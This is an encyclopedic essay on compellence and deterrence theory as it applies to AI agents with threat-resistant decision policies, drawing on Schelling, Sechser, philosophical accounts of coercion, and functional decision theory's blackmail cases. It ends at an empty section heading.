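# Compellence against AI agents that refuse to concede to threats

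## Deterrence, compellence and how a threat works

Coercion is threatening harm to change what another party chooses, and it takes two forms. Deterrence is threatening harm to keep the target from doing something. Compellence is threatening or inflicting harm to make the target do, stop or undo something. A government practises deterrence when it promises to retaliate if its neighbour invades, and compellence when it promises to bomb the neighbour until the neighbour hands over a province. Most of the theory concerns states, though kidnappers, strikers and parents use the same methods.

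The target can also be an AI agent, a software system that decides and acts on behalf of a principal (a person, a commander or a state). Its designers may have given it a threat-resistant policy, which is a decision rule under which threatening the agent does not benefit the coercer. The simplest such rule is to always refuse. Whether compellence can work on such an agent, and what its principal suffers when a coercer tries, depends first on how threats work against any target.

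### Brute force and coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking something and making someone give it. Brute force depends on relative strength, so an army strong enough to occupy a town does not need the town's consent. Coercion works through the other side's wants and fears, which requires a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose, and who sees the harm coming. The victim must also be able to avoid the harm by complying, because a prisoner who will be killed either way has no reason to cooperate.

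A threat therefore needs the target's cooperation, however unwilling, to work. Tami Davis Biddle, in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, stresses that the target decides the outcome, and that officers tend to dislike the idea of coercion for that reason. The two sides must also have a bargain to strike. For Schelling, this meant that the coercer must care more about what the target can do for it than about the target's pain, and that complying must be less bad for the target than the pain.

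Schelling gives the example of drivers who dispute a right of way by threatening each other with a collision. The threat works only if the other driver values his car and is in control of it. "The threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle," Schelling wrote in 1966, when such a vehicle had nobody aboard to make a choice. An AI agent does make choices, and it looks after things that its principal values, so someone can try to influence it by threatening to damage those things. Whether the threat makes any difference depends on the agent's decision rule.

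A threat's effect also depends on whether the people harmed are the ones who decide. Schelling observed that the German air raids of 1940 might frighten Londoners into changing their behaviour, while Churchill's government saw a few casualties as a cause of inefficiency and no reason to change policy. The same harm can coerce the people who suffer it but only wear down the authority above them. An AI agent separates these roles by design, since the principal bears the loss and the agent decides how to respond to the threat.

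### How compellence differs from deterrence

Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, because he could find no better term. He wrote that compellence differs from deterrence mainly in timing and initiative.

Deterrence leaves the first move to the target. A country lays a minefield, announces it and waits, ideally forever. A compeller has to start something. Schelling illustrates the difference with a car parked across a road. Its driver has nothing more to do, and a collision happens only if someone else decides to drive into him. A second driver who wants the parked car moved has to go so fast that he can no longer stop, while leaving the first driver just enough time to get out of the way. Often the only way to become committed to an action is to begin it, so a compeller tends to inflict harm *until* the target acts, whereas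 a deterrer threatens harm *if* the target acts. The compeller must therefore be able to tolerate the harm itself for as long as the pressure takes to work. A deterrer can rig an enormous bomb to a trip-wire because the bomb never goes off if the threat succeeds, but holding up the same bomb and ordering somebody to move is much less convincing.

In Schelling's view, a compellent demand needs a deadline, unlike a deterrent such as a minefield, because a target with no deadline can always comply tomorrow. The deadline must be long enough for the target to comply but short enough that it has to act. In practice, the political scientist Todd Sechser (2011) found in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, a catalogue of such threats between states, that they rarely came with an explicit deadline, since leaders like to keep their freedom of action. The demand itself can also be unclear, because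 "go back", unlike "stop where you are", does not specify how far.

Giving in to a compellent threat is also more visible than giving in to a deterrent one. A state that refrains from invading need never admit that a threat stopped it, since it may never have meant to invade, but a state that dismantles something already in place can't explain its action so easily. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States pressed the Soviet Union into withdrawing missiles from Cuba, and Soviet leaders could hardly claim that they had been about to remove them anyway. Public pressure can therefore make it harder for a state to give way. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, used to say that his country had no vital interest in Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast, but could not let itself be forced to evacuate it. Schelling thought that a coercer might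 sometimes do better with a private or even a vague demand, which is less embarrassing to meet, though also harder to understand.

Deterrence and compellence also differ in how easily the coercer can give assurance, the promise that a target which complies will not face punishment or further pressure. Every threat needs this promise, because "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes that stopping will save him. A deterrer demonstrates it every day by leaving a compliant target alone, but a compeller asks the target to give something up first and trust that no second demand will follow. That is hard to demonstrate in advance without a long record of kept promises. Schelling remarked that ordinary blackmailers have the same problem. Where compliance takes time, the coercer may also want some hold over the target after the pressure ends. Schelling cited a British account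 of bombing the villages of rebellious tribesmen, in which the terms included hostages, apparently in part so that the air force could enforce the terms later without bombing again.

A coercer can sometimes recover part of the deterrer's advantage by choosing an action that leaves the next, more dangerous move to the other side. President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba could not remove the missiles already there. But once the ships were in position they could wait, and the Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to tell its freighters whether to seek a collision or turn round.

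### The patrol example

A numerical example shows where a threat's credibility comes from. A coercer threatens to sink the patrol boats an AI agent commands unless the agent withdraws them. The figures below measure gains and losses against the baseline, which is what would have happened without the threat. The target's figures represent the interests of the principal, which the agent is there to protect.

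| Outcome | Target | Coercer |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, or a threat that the coercer drops after a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| The agent withdraws the boats | −10 | +10 |
| The agent refuses and the coercer sinks the boats | −30 | −4 |

Suppose first that the coercer remains free to choose after it hears the agent's answer. If the agent refuses, the coercer can sink the boats and lose 4, or drop the matter and lose nothing, so it drops the matter. The agent can foresee this, so it compares 0 for refusing with −10 for withdrawing, and refuses. The threat is not credible in the sense Slantchev uses in his work on military coercion, which requires that carrying out the threat after a refusal be in the coercer's interest. An agent needs no special policy to refuse here, because it will do so if it simply weighs the consequences of each answer.

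Most threats have this weakness, since harming people usually leaves the threatener worse off too. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, Daniel Ellsberg analysed a game with the same structure, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener punishes or accepts. He listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably; pledge something it will lose if it doesn't follow through; leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do; or appear irrational, if necessary by being irrational.

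Suppose the coercer deposits a sum worth 6 with a third party and forfeits it if the agent refuses and the boats stay afloat. If the agent refuses, the coercer would lose 6 by backing down but only 4 by sinking the boats, so it will sink them. The deposit is a commitment, an arrangement made in advance that fixes what the coercer will do later even when doing it brings a loss. An automatic weapon that nobody can recall would have the same effect.

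If the coercer is committed to carrying out its threat and the agent knows this, the calculation reverses. The agent loses 10 by withdrawing and 30 by refusing, so giving in looks better by 20. A coercer that expects the agent to reason this way will make the threat, because it gains 10 by doing so and nothing by staying silent.

Threat-resistant policies matter in this situation. An agent that refuses even a committed coercer ends up with −30, when conceding would have given it −10. But a coercer that knew beforehand that the agent would refuse would expect to lose 4 by committing itself and to gain nothing. It would do better to leave the boats alone, and the agent would then lose nothing. A policy of refusal therefore gives the agent its worst result once a threat has been made, but its best result if it keeps coercers from making threats. The policy can prevent a threat only if the coercer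 knows about it before committing itself.

### Critical risk

Few targets can be certain whether a coercer is committed. They have to guess, and there is a simple formula for how confident they must be before yielding makes sense. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked it out for nuclear war. He asked how probable an American attack would have to seem before the Soviet government preferred to strike first. Waiting is a gamble between peace and being struck, and he treated striking first as a single outcome of known value. He gave the name "critical risk" to the probability at which the two options come out equal:

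critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) ÷ (value of peace − value of being struck)

The same ratio applies to the victim of a threat. In the patrol example, refusing yields 0 if the coercer is bluffing and −30 if it is not, while withdrawing always yields −10. The critical risk is 10/30, or one third. If the agent puts the chance of punishment at 25%, the expected loss from refusing is 7.5 and it should refuse. At 50%, the expected loss is 15 and it should withdraw. This assumes that the agent chooses each act by its expected losses. An agent that always refuses has no critical risk, because it would refuse even if punishment were certain.

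To compel a target, a coercer must convince it that the probability of punishment is higher than the loss from conceding divided by the loss from punishment. If the target loses 25 by conceding and 30 if punished, that threshold is five-sixths. If it loses 10 by conceding and 100 if punished, the threshold is only one tenth. A more severe threat can still be less effective, because inflicting a severe punishment often hurts the coercer too, and the probability of punishment may fall faster than the threshold does.

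The same arithmetic applies to assurance. Suppose the boats remain within range after they withdraw, so the coercer might sink them anyway. The agent's expected loss is 30 times the chance of punishment if it refuses, and 10 plus 30 times the chance of punishment if it complies. Yielding is worthwhile only if refusal raises the chance of punishment by more than a third, or about 33 percentage points. An agent that expects punishment with probability 50% if it refuses and 20% if it complies should therefore refuse, because the gap is only 30 points. A reputation for punishing agents that comply weakens a coercer's threats, just as a reputation for bluffing does.

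### The record between states

Sechser searched catalogues of disputes and histories of conflict for cases between November 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the material status quo and threatened military force if it did not. He found 210 cases, and in 87 of them (41.4%) the target complied with the main substance of the demands.

That figure depends on his coding rules. He left out threats between states already at war, threats against rebels and other non-state groups, and demands that the coercer never spelled out. He also did not count military victory as compliance. The 1990 threat demanding that Iraq leave Kuwait therefore counts as a failure, because Iraq refused and a coalition had to drive its army out. He included threats that may have been bluffs, because a bluff that is obvious in hindsight may not have been obvious at the time.

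Sechser's requirement of a *material* change addresses an older objection by Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein. They had criticised an earlier dataset for classing American threats against China in the 1950s as deterrence in defence of Taiwan. From Beijing's perspective, they argued, the same threats were compellent, since they forced China to accept the division of its country. Sechser used actual possession as his baseline, without judging who deserved what. This makes the coding consistent, but it does not tell a target which baseline to use when deciding whether a demand is a threat, or only an offer or a warning.

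Other estimates are a little lower. Biddle reports that the political scientist Alexander Downes reviewed five studies and put the success rate of compellence at about 35%. In *Standoffs*, a chapter on nuclear weapons in crises, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) applied a stricter rule to Sechser's data, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the coercer used no force. A little over 30% of threats met that standard.

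Military strength did not seem to help. Coercers that outspent their targets militarily succeeded in 36% of cases, while those that spent less succeeded in 60%. Success was much more clearly associated with visible preparation. Threats accompanied by mobilisation or conspicuous manoeuvres worked half the time, and threats without them worked one time in eight. This fits Slantchev's argument that a state can make its threats credible by doing things that a state unwilling to fight would not dare to do. However, neither of Sechser's comparisons controls for other factors.

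Nuclear weapons are a harsher test of the idea that a bigger punishment makes a better threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed coercers succeeded 20% of the time and others 32%. When only the coercer had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, against 33% in all other cases. A statistical model that allowed for the stakes, the conventional balance and other factors predicted success rates of 29% for nuclear coercers and 41% for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence therefore shows no sign of the advantage that many strategists had assumed, though it also does not show that nuclear weapons make compellence harder.

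Their explanation resembles the critical-risk formula. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing a disputed city or rescuing hostages, so a coercer can use them only to punish. Nuclear punishment would provoke an enormous backlash, and a coercer's demands rarely concern its own survival. Targets therefore conclude that the coercer will not carry out the punishment. In 1968 North Korea kept the crew of the *Pueblo*, a captured American ship, despite threats from a nuclear superpower, although it would have lost little materially by releasing them.

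Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, accept much of this but object that the statistics cover threats by states that own nuclear weapons, and are little evidence about threats to use them. They could find only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, two of them so opaque or badly executed that they barely qualify, and they put the success rate at 30%. With so few cases, a few successes strongly affect the rate. They consider three cases plausible successes: the American threat against Japan in 1945, the Cuban crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969.

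### Why compellent threats often fail

Sechser surveys several competing explanations for why compellence is difficult. Schelling argued that the coercer has to move first, which makes the threat less believable. Barry Posen argued that a target that gives in invites further demands, which is the assurance problem from the target's point of view. Robert Art pointed to the humiliation of a visible surrender. Psychologists' work on loss aversion suggests that people also resist giving up what they have more fiercely than they pursue gains. Sechser himself has argued that a powerful coercer raises the reputational stakes for its target, which would help explain why powerful coercers have a poor record.

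These causes would not all apply to an AI agent. Humiliation and loss aversion are human traits, which an agent might lack or might have learned from human writing. But any agent that expects to face the coercer again has reason to fear repeated demands.

Some threats may fail without the coercer having made a mistake. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser points out that coercers want large concessions but also want to avoid war, which becomes more likely as they ask for more. A coercer may knowingly choose a demand that some targets will reject, much as a seller sets a price that some buyers will not pay. A failure rate of 60% would then partly reflect how much coercers ask for. A few coercers want the target to refuse. Austria-Hungary seems to have made its July 1914 ultimatum to Serbia deliberately unacceptable so that a rejection would justify a war.

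The explanation with the widest consequences is selection, meaning that states do not enter crises at random. A target that would obviously yield may give way before it is threatened, or never take the step that would provoke a threat, so no explicit threat is recorded. A sensible coercer also does not threaten a target that would obviously refuse. The remaining cases are those in which each side thought it had a chance. Downes and Glaser conclude that strength and interests cannot predict who wins a crisis, because they already affected who entered it, and that the outcome depends on what the two sides reveal about their resolve during the crisis. They make an exception for surprise threats. A target that did not expect a nuclear threat has not already allowed for it, so a large nuclear advantage should help the coercer, as they think it did against Japan.

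Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for a version of this selection effect and found little evidence of it. If nuclear states did badly because they picked the hardest disputes, their demands should have concerned territory or leadership more often than other states' demands did. They did so less often, in 51% of cases against 72%. The findings also held in a model that jointly estimated whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would work. These tests count against the explanation that nuclear states chose higher-stakes disputes, but they cannot detect quiet concessions made before any threat, or threats that coercers considered and decided not to make.

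The second gap is the serious one for a policy of refusal, because when such a policy works, no threat occurs and historians have nothing to record. If coercers knew that a state would never yield, it would enter Sechser's data only when one of them misjudged it or wanted a refusal as a pretext. Each time, it would appear as a target that had stood firm and perhaps suffered heavily for it.

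## Which demands a threat-resistant agent refuses

Refusing demands can only prevent harm that a coercer threatens in the hope of a concession. Some harm will come for other reasons. An agent that refused every unwelcome demand would ignore a notice to move its ship off a firing range, even though the firing would go ahead whether or not the ship moved. The agent therefore has to recognise threats, and philosophers and decision theorists disagree about what counts as one.

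### Threats, offers and warnings

Modern discussion of coercion mostly starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version of his conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, one party coerces another if it aims to keep the other from doing something and announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive than not doing it. The other party must also believe the announcement and hold back partly because of it. These conditions cover compellence too, since the coercer can aim to stop something already under way, such as keeping patrol boats on station. They also require success, so by Nozick's definition one can only attempt to coerce an agent that always refuses.

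An offer has the same logical form as a threat, because in both cases one thing will follow if the target agrees and another if it does not. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The usual way to tell them apart is to compare the outcome the target likes less with a baseline, which is what would otherwise have happened. A passer-by who keeps her wallet normally comes to no harm, so the robber is threatening her. A customer who doesn't pay for a holiday normally doesn't get one, so a travel agent who asks for payment is making an offer.

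*Coercive Offers* presents a compact version that Steiner proposed in 1975. Let *a* be the value to the target of complying, *b* the value of refusing, and *n* the value if nobody had made the proposal.

- Offer: a > b = n
- Threat: n > a > b
- "Throffer", a mixture of the two: a > n > b

In the patrol example, *a* is −10, *b* is −30 and *n* is 0, so the demand is a threat. If the coercer also paid the target 15 for withdrawing, *a* would rise to 5 and the proposal would become a throffer. The agent could then withdraw for the payment, as it would have without the threat. *Coercive Offers* objects that the formula fails for bad offers, which the target would rather decline (*b* is higher than *a*). That matters little here, since a bad offer puts no pressure on the target.

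A warning gives the listener information, whereas a threat, as Schiller puts it in *Is that a threat?*, is meant to change the conditions under which the listener decides. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Martin Gunderson, in which a dancer tells his partner that he will step on her foot unless she keeps time. He is warning her if he means that he will do it by accident, and threatening her if he means that he will do it on purpose.

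Many military announcements fall between threats and warnings. Schelling (1980) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a country saying it will fight if attacked is only reporting its own incentives. The harm would be deliberate, but the country would want to inflict it once attacked, so the announcement works like a warning for the target. Schelling contrasted this with a threat of massive retaliation against small encroachments, where the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat either before or after the event.

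Schelling held that a threatener must visibly prefer not to carry out the threat. Nozick disagreed, because someone can issue a threat while secretly hoping that the target resists. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* gives the example of a leader who has long wanted some territory and threatens to annex it if the other side keeps its troops in place, but who feels bound to hold back if the troops leave. This is surely a threat in the ordinary sense, but a policy of refusal would not remove the leader's reason for making it, so a threat-resistant agent needs a narrower definition.

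### Would the coercer do it anyway?

Decision theorists who favour ignoring extortion decide which demands to refuse by the coercer's motive. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a blog post about voters who planned to punish a candidate they preferred, quotes a version of this test by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory. In his view, the voters were making a threat because they would hurt the candidate, Kamala Harris, more than they would "if Harris was a rock". A rock does not respond to incentives, so nobody would harm one to change its behaviour.

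A deterrent threat is conditional on what the target does, so "anyway" here means that the coercer would inflict the harm if the target did the thing the coercer objects to and the coercer had no hope of influencing the target. If so, the agent should weigh the harm as it would weigh bad weather. Otherwise, the coercer is threatening the harm only to influence the agent, and the agent should ignore it.

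In the patrol example, sinking the boats leaves the coercer 4 worse off, so it would leave them alone if they could not respond to a demand. It threatens harm only to influence the target. In a variant, the boats block a channel the coercer wants to use, and sinking them brings it a net gain of 4, so it would sink them even if they could not respond. The target's baseline is now −30, its outcome without any demand, and withdrawing at −10 leaves it 20 better off. By Steiner's formula, the same ultimatum is now an offer. The coercer has a reason to make it, since it gains 10 if the boats leave and only 4 if it has to sink them. An agent that refused this offer would lose its boats without deterring anyone.

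The two versions have the same wording and the same losses for the target, and differ only in the coercer's payoff, which the agent may not know. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay by Mikhail Samin on the forum LessWrong, recommends that an agent refuse if it knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. One reader objected that a driver swerves to avoid a rolling boulder without knowing anything about payoffs.

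Whether the agent should refuse depends on how common each kind of coercer is. Suppose the agent cannot tell them apart, and a policy of refusal would keep away every coercer that only wants a concession. If the agent yields to everyone, it loses 10 each time. If it refuses everyone, it loses 30 whenever the coercer would have sunk the boats anyway, and nothing otherwise. Refusing is therefore better if fewer than one in three potential coercers would have sunk the boats anyway. This threshold is the critical-risk ratio again, applied to the coercer's motives instead of the chance that it is bluffing.

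### Hard to compel, hard to deter

None of this depends on whether the coercer wants the target to act or to refrain from acting. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, notes that threats and promises can each serve either deterrence or compellence, and the same is true of harm the coercer would inflict anyway and harm it threatens in order to influence the target.

| | Harm the coercer would inflict anyway | Harm threatened only for its effect |
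|---|---|---|
| **Deterrence** | "If your troops cross the border, we will fight them." The defender would rather fight than lose the land. | "If you seize one outpost, we will destroy a city." Destroying the city would not recover the outpost, and it invites reprisals. |
| **Compellence** | "Get your boats out of the channel by noon, because we are clearing it." The coercer wants the channel open whether or not anyone listens. | "Cede the province or we will shell your capital." The shelling gains the coercer nothing except a concession. |

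Real cases can be hard to place. Western navies' threats to shell East Asian ports unless local rulers signed treaties mostly belong in the bottom right, because the colonial powers wanted the treaties and had little to gain from ruining the ports. In March 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq or face war. This was also compellence, but if the American government preferred invading to leaving Saddam in power, it would have invaded even if it had made no demand.

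The argument for ignoring threats applies to the whole right-hand column, including the deterrent cell, which contains some of the most important deterrent threats. Schelling remarked that killing a hundred million people in the Soviet Union would be useless for stopping a Soviet attack, especially if the killing came afterwards. Nuclear retaliation of that kind is almost purely harm for effect, so an agent that ignored all such harm would disregard it when deciding whether to strike first.

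The patrol example shows why the agent cannot easily resist only compellent threats or only deterrent ones. Suppose the boats are in port and the agent would send them into disputed waters, but the coercer threatens to sink any that come. Compared with sailing unthreatened, the agent loses 10 and the coercer gains 10 if the boats stay in port. If the boats are sunk, the agent loses 30 and the coercer loses 4. These payoffs are the same as in the original example, although the threat is now deterrent. A decision rule that depends only on the two sides' payoffs relative to the baseline must therefore treat the two cases alike.

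A thoroughly resistant agent would still respond to defence. It has to allow for a coercer that would fight for the waters because it values them, or that can physically keep the boats out. It would ignore threats of punishment that would leave the punisher worse off, which are much of what states rely on when they cannot defend something directly. Resistance does not by itself make an agent aggressive, but it removes one restraint on an agent that already wants to sail.

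Few advocates of ignoring extortion want that result. In the discussion below his essay, Samin says that a country should very transparently answer a nuclear strike with a nuclear strike. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, says that retaliation hurts both sides, as extortion does, but differs because it follows an uncooperative or harmful act by the other party. This distinction preserves deterrence only if the agent can say which acts are uncooperative.

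A designer could instead tell the agent to refuse demands to give up what its principal holds but heed demands not to take more. This rule uses possession as the baseline, as Sechser did when he coded compellent threats. The agent could still be deterred, but a coercer could disguise a demand of the first kind as one of the second. For example, it might declare that any boat found in a certain zone after Friday is an intruder, which presents a demand that boats already there leave as an attempt to deter intrusion. Lebow and Stein saw the same ambiguity in American threats over Taiwan.

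### Hard cases

A threat-resistant agent should pay its mortgage. The bank can recover its money by repossessing the house and selling it, so it would do this even to a borrower who never answered its letters. Samin says the agent should also pay rent, because a landlord evicts a tenant to let the home to another.

If a debt costs more to collect than it brings in, the lender sues only to influence how borrowers behave, and an agent applying the test mechanically would default. But a lender who foresaw this would never have lent to it. Schelling points out that companies value the "right" to be sued because it gives them the power to make a promise. An agent that wants loans or treaties therefore has its own reason to honour penalties it agreed to beforehand, even if imposing them would leave the other side worse off. This reason doesn't apply to most military ultimatums, because they don't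 enforce a prior agreement.

**Fines and taxes.** A city may collect fines partly for the revenue, in which case it would collect them even if they deterred no one. If it punishes only to discourage offences, it is less clear whether a threat-resistant agent would refuse to comply. Samin argues that prison makes sense as a way to keep offenders from committing more crimes, but that punishment meant only to deter would not work on smarter agents. He is less sure about taxes, which he thinks most people want everyone to pay so that government works. A reader replied that even a smart individual should obey the law, since the state gains by making an example of offenders.

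Both can be right, but about different populations. Ordinary drivers respond to fines, so the city has a reason to fine even the one driver who never will. If no driver responded, the fines would deter nobody and the city would lose that reason. The same applies to a coercer with an audience. If sinking the boats would frighten other neighbours into concessions worth 7, the coercer gains 3 overall by sinking them, whatever this agent does. A resistant agent among many compliant targets therefore gets much less protection from its policy than it would if the others refused too.

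**Sanctions already in force.** Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how others ought to treat him. Nozick resolved such conflicts by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

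A blockade that has lasted a year raises the same problem. A promise to lift it in return for a withdrawal is an offer when measured against the expected course of events. But compellence often works by inflicting harm until the target acts, so this baseline would turn any compellent threat into an offer once the coercer had kept it up for long enough. Suppose the target loses 3 a month from the blockade and would lose 10 by withdrawing. An agent that considered only future losses would withdraw if it expected four more months of blockade. A resistant agent would have to consider whether the coercer would have begun the blockade against a target that was sure never to yield. The coercer probably would not have if it is forgoing trade merely to apply pressure. If it is keeping weapons parts out of the target's hands, it may well have, and lifting the blockade is then a real concession.

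If an agent's forces seize a strip of territory on Monday and the owner orders them out on Tuesday, the demand is compellent when judged by who holds the land. A rule of never giving up what one holds would therefore let the agent keep whatever it could grab quickly. The do-it-anyway test gives a better answer if the owner values the land enough to retake it by force, because the agent then has to expect a fight. If the land is not worth a war and the owner threatens to bomb a distant city instead, the test tells the agent to stay. Many people would find that perverse, because it lets an agent keep anything it seizes that is too small to fight over.

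In Schelling's example from June 1945, de Gaulle's troops had occupied a province in northern Italy and announced that they would treat any allied attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Schelling believed that gradual pressure, like a landlord shutting off a tenant's utilities, got them to leave without a fight. An agent that never gave in to harm inflicted to make it concede might have stayed.

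**A coercer that changes its own preferences.** In the patrol example, a deposit of 6 made the coercer prefer sinking the boats to backing down. A coercer might go further and make itself enjoy sinking boats, perhaps by handing the decision to a human or artificial commander who does. Once the agent refused, such a coercer would inflict the harm anyway. If the agent yielded for that reason, every coercer would have an incentive to change its preferences in the same way.

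Samin answers by tracing the preference to its origin. An agent should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody became, or sent, because they expected others to swerve. Another participant added that a player who turns into a rock for one encounter and collects the winnings afterwards was never just a rock. In principle this closes the loophole, but it requires the agent to know how its opponent's motives arose. A government may have taught its population to hate a neighbour for domestic reasons, for bargaining advantage, or for both over several generations, and the agent would have to work out which before it could tell a warning from a threat.

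### Whether a neutral baseline exists

The do-it-anyway test appears to require only facts about what the coercer wants, not moral judgement. *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines extortion in similar terms, as a threat to make the other party worse off than under a "default option". It suggests that the default might be what each side would do if it were simply maximising its own utility, but acknowledges that the notion is vague.

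Philosophers have argued over the same point for decades. Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes the statistical baseline, which is how events would normally be expected to go, from the moral baseline, which is how morality requires them to go. David Zimmerman uses the statistical baseline, while Alan Wertheimer uses a moral one, so that a proposal is a threat only if refusing would leave the target worse off than it ought to be. Wertheimer's account explains why an employer who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not seem to be coercing anyone, while one who demands sex on the same terms does. It is less successful with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot", which seems coercive however justified it is.

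The statistical baseline also has a problem. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than they were, yet is only making a poorer offer. Nozick also switched between baselines. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* criticises him for using morality as the baseline in the slave case but normal practice in a case where a drug dealer demands an unpleasant favour on top of the usual price.

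Ordinary haggling causes the same difficulty for the decision theorists. A seller who turns down a profitable sale because the price is insulting hurts both parties, and does so only to influence what buyers offer. By the do-it-anyway test that is a threat, and a resistant buyer should ignore it. In a passage that *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* quotes, Yudkowsky proposes first settling what division would be fair and then defining a threat relative to that. He admits that the concept is "not theoretically solid". The definition is also not neutral, since two parties who disagree about fairness will disagree about who is threatening whom.

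The agent's own policy has the same problem. When the coercer is committed, refusing leaves the agent with −30 instead of −10 and the coercer with −4 instead of +10, so the only reason to refuse is the effect on coercers. To the coercer, "I will refuse whatever you do" is itself a deterrent threat, and a coercer that applied the test to it would ignore it.

The two positions differ only once someone chooses a baseline. If the baseline is no contact at all, a coercer that stays away keeps its 0, so the agent's policy does not make it worse off, while the coercer's threat leaves the agent to choose between −10 and −30. This asymmetry assumes that the boats have a right to be where they are. If the coercer regards the waters as its own, the patrols already reduce its payoff by 10, and its demand is an attempt to end that loss.

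*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests judging such disputes by whether the average party is better off if a given practice exists. Laws that punish people for failing to rescue strangers look like extortion by the default-option definition, since an egoist would otherwise walk past, but most people gain from them. That standard is useful for designing laws but hardly helps an agent facing an ultimatum. The agent's designer would need something more specific, such as recognised borders or the text of a treaty. The UN Charter forbids threats of force against any state's territorial integrity, which settles the clear cases but not those where the two sides disagree about whose territory it is. In those cases, an agent that takes its own government's claims as the baseline will treat the neighbour's demands as extortion, while an agent built the same way by the neighbour will treat the patrols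 as the original offence.

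## The argument for refusing every threat

Suppose the agent's designer has settled on a baseline, and the demand the agent faces is a threat by that baseline. Decision theorists who favour ignoring extortion think the agent should refuse, even if the punishment is severe. Their argument has five steps.

1. The coercer can predict how the target responds to threats.
2. The coercer makes a threat only if it expects to gain from it.
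3. The coercer therefore leaves a target alone if it predicts a refusal.
4. A policy of refusing therefore serves the target better than a policy of yielding.
5. It is therefore rational for the target to refuse, even after a threat has arrived.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims that may be false, because coercers misjudge their targets and some make threats even when they expect a refusal. If both steps are true, steps 3 and 4 follow. In the patrol example, a coercer that foresees a refusal does better to leave the boats alone.

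Step 5 is a claim about what rationality requires, and facts about coercers can't settle it. Once a committed threat has been made, an agent that follows the argument must accept −30, even though it could still get −10 by conceding.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend the whole argument, including step 5. They illustrate it with a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish the information, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. She predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program then sends the agent a letter, and the agent must decide whether to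 pay.

The answer depends on which theory of rational choice the agent follows.

| Theory | Loss if the agent pays | Loss if the agent refuses | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| Evidential decision theory | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| Functional decision theory | $1,000 | $0, because no letter comes | Refuse |

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that will cause the best outcome. The program is already running and the agent cannot change that, so an agent following this theory compares only the two losses and pays. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act one would most like to learn one had performed. An agent holding the letter would rather learn that it will pay than that it will refuse, so it pays too.

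Functional decision theory is the view that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted, including in the blackmailer's prediction. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer predicts payment and sends the letter, but if it is "refuse", she predicts refusal and never starts the program. The agent compares everything that happens in each case and refuses.

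The agent's choice and an earlier prediction of it can be linked without a signal going into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because they are working out the same sum, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence". In their view, an agent that imagines itself refusing while the blackmailer still predicts payment is like someone who imagines the two calculators giving different answers to the same sum.

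With a perfect predictor, an agent that refuses never receives a letter, so the advice to refuse covers a situation that cannot arise. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also consider a blackmailer who sometimes wrongly predicts that an agent will pay. If she does so 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the agent should refuse even with the letter in its hand. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average and the agent should pay. (The paper prints this rate as 0.011%, evidently a slip, since the two policies cost the same at 0.1%.)

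Functional decision theory therefore does not recommend refusing every threat regardless of the odds. In the patrol example, the break-even rate is one in three, which equals the critical risk.

Agents that follow the other two theories can see that they are easy targets. Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, they would pay for a way to bind themselves to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against those theories, since an agent following functional decision theory would refuse without having to bind itself.

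A second case, XOR Blackmail, is used to show a further weakness in evidential decision theory. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it is infested and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying would be evidence that the house is sound, so evidential decision theory recommends it. Causal and functional decision theory both recommend refusing, because paying does not affect whether the house has termites. An agent that follows evidential decision theory can therefore lose money to someone who has no power to harm it.

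### Gauthier's two theories

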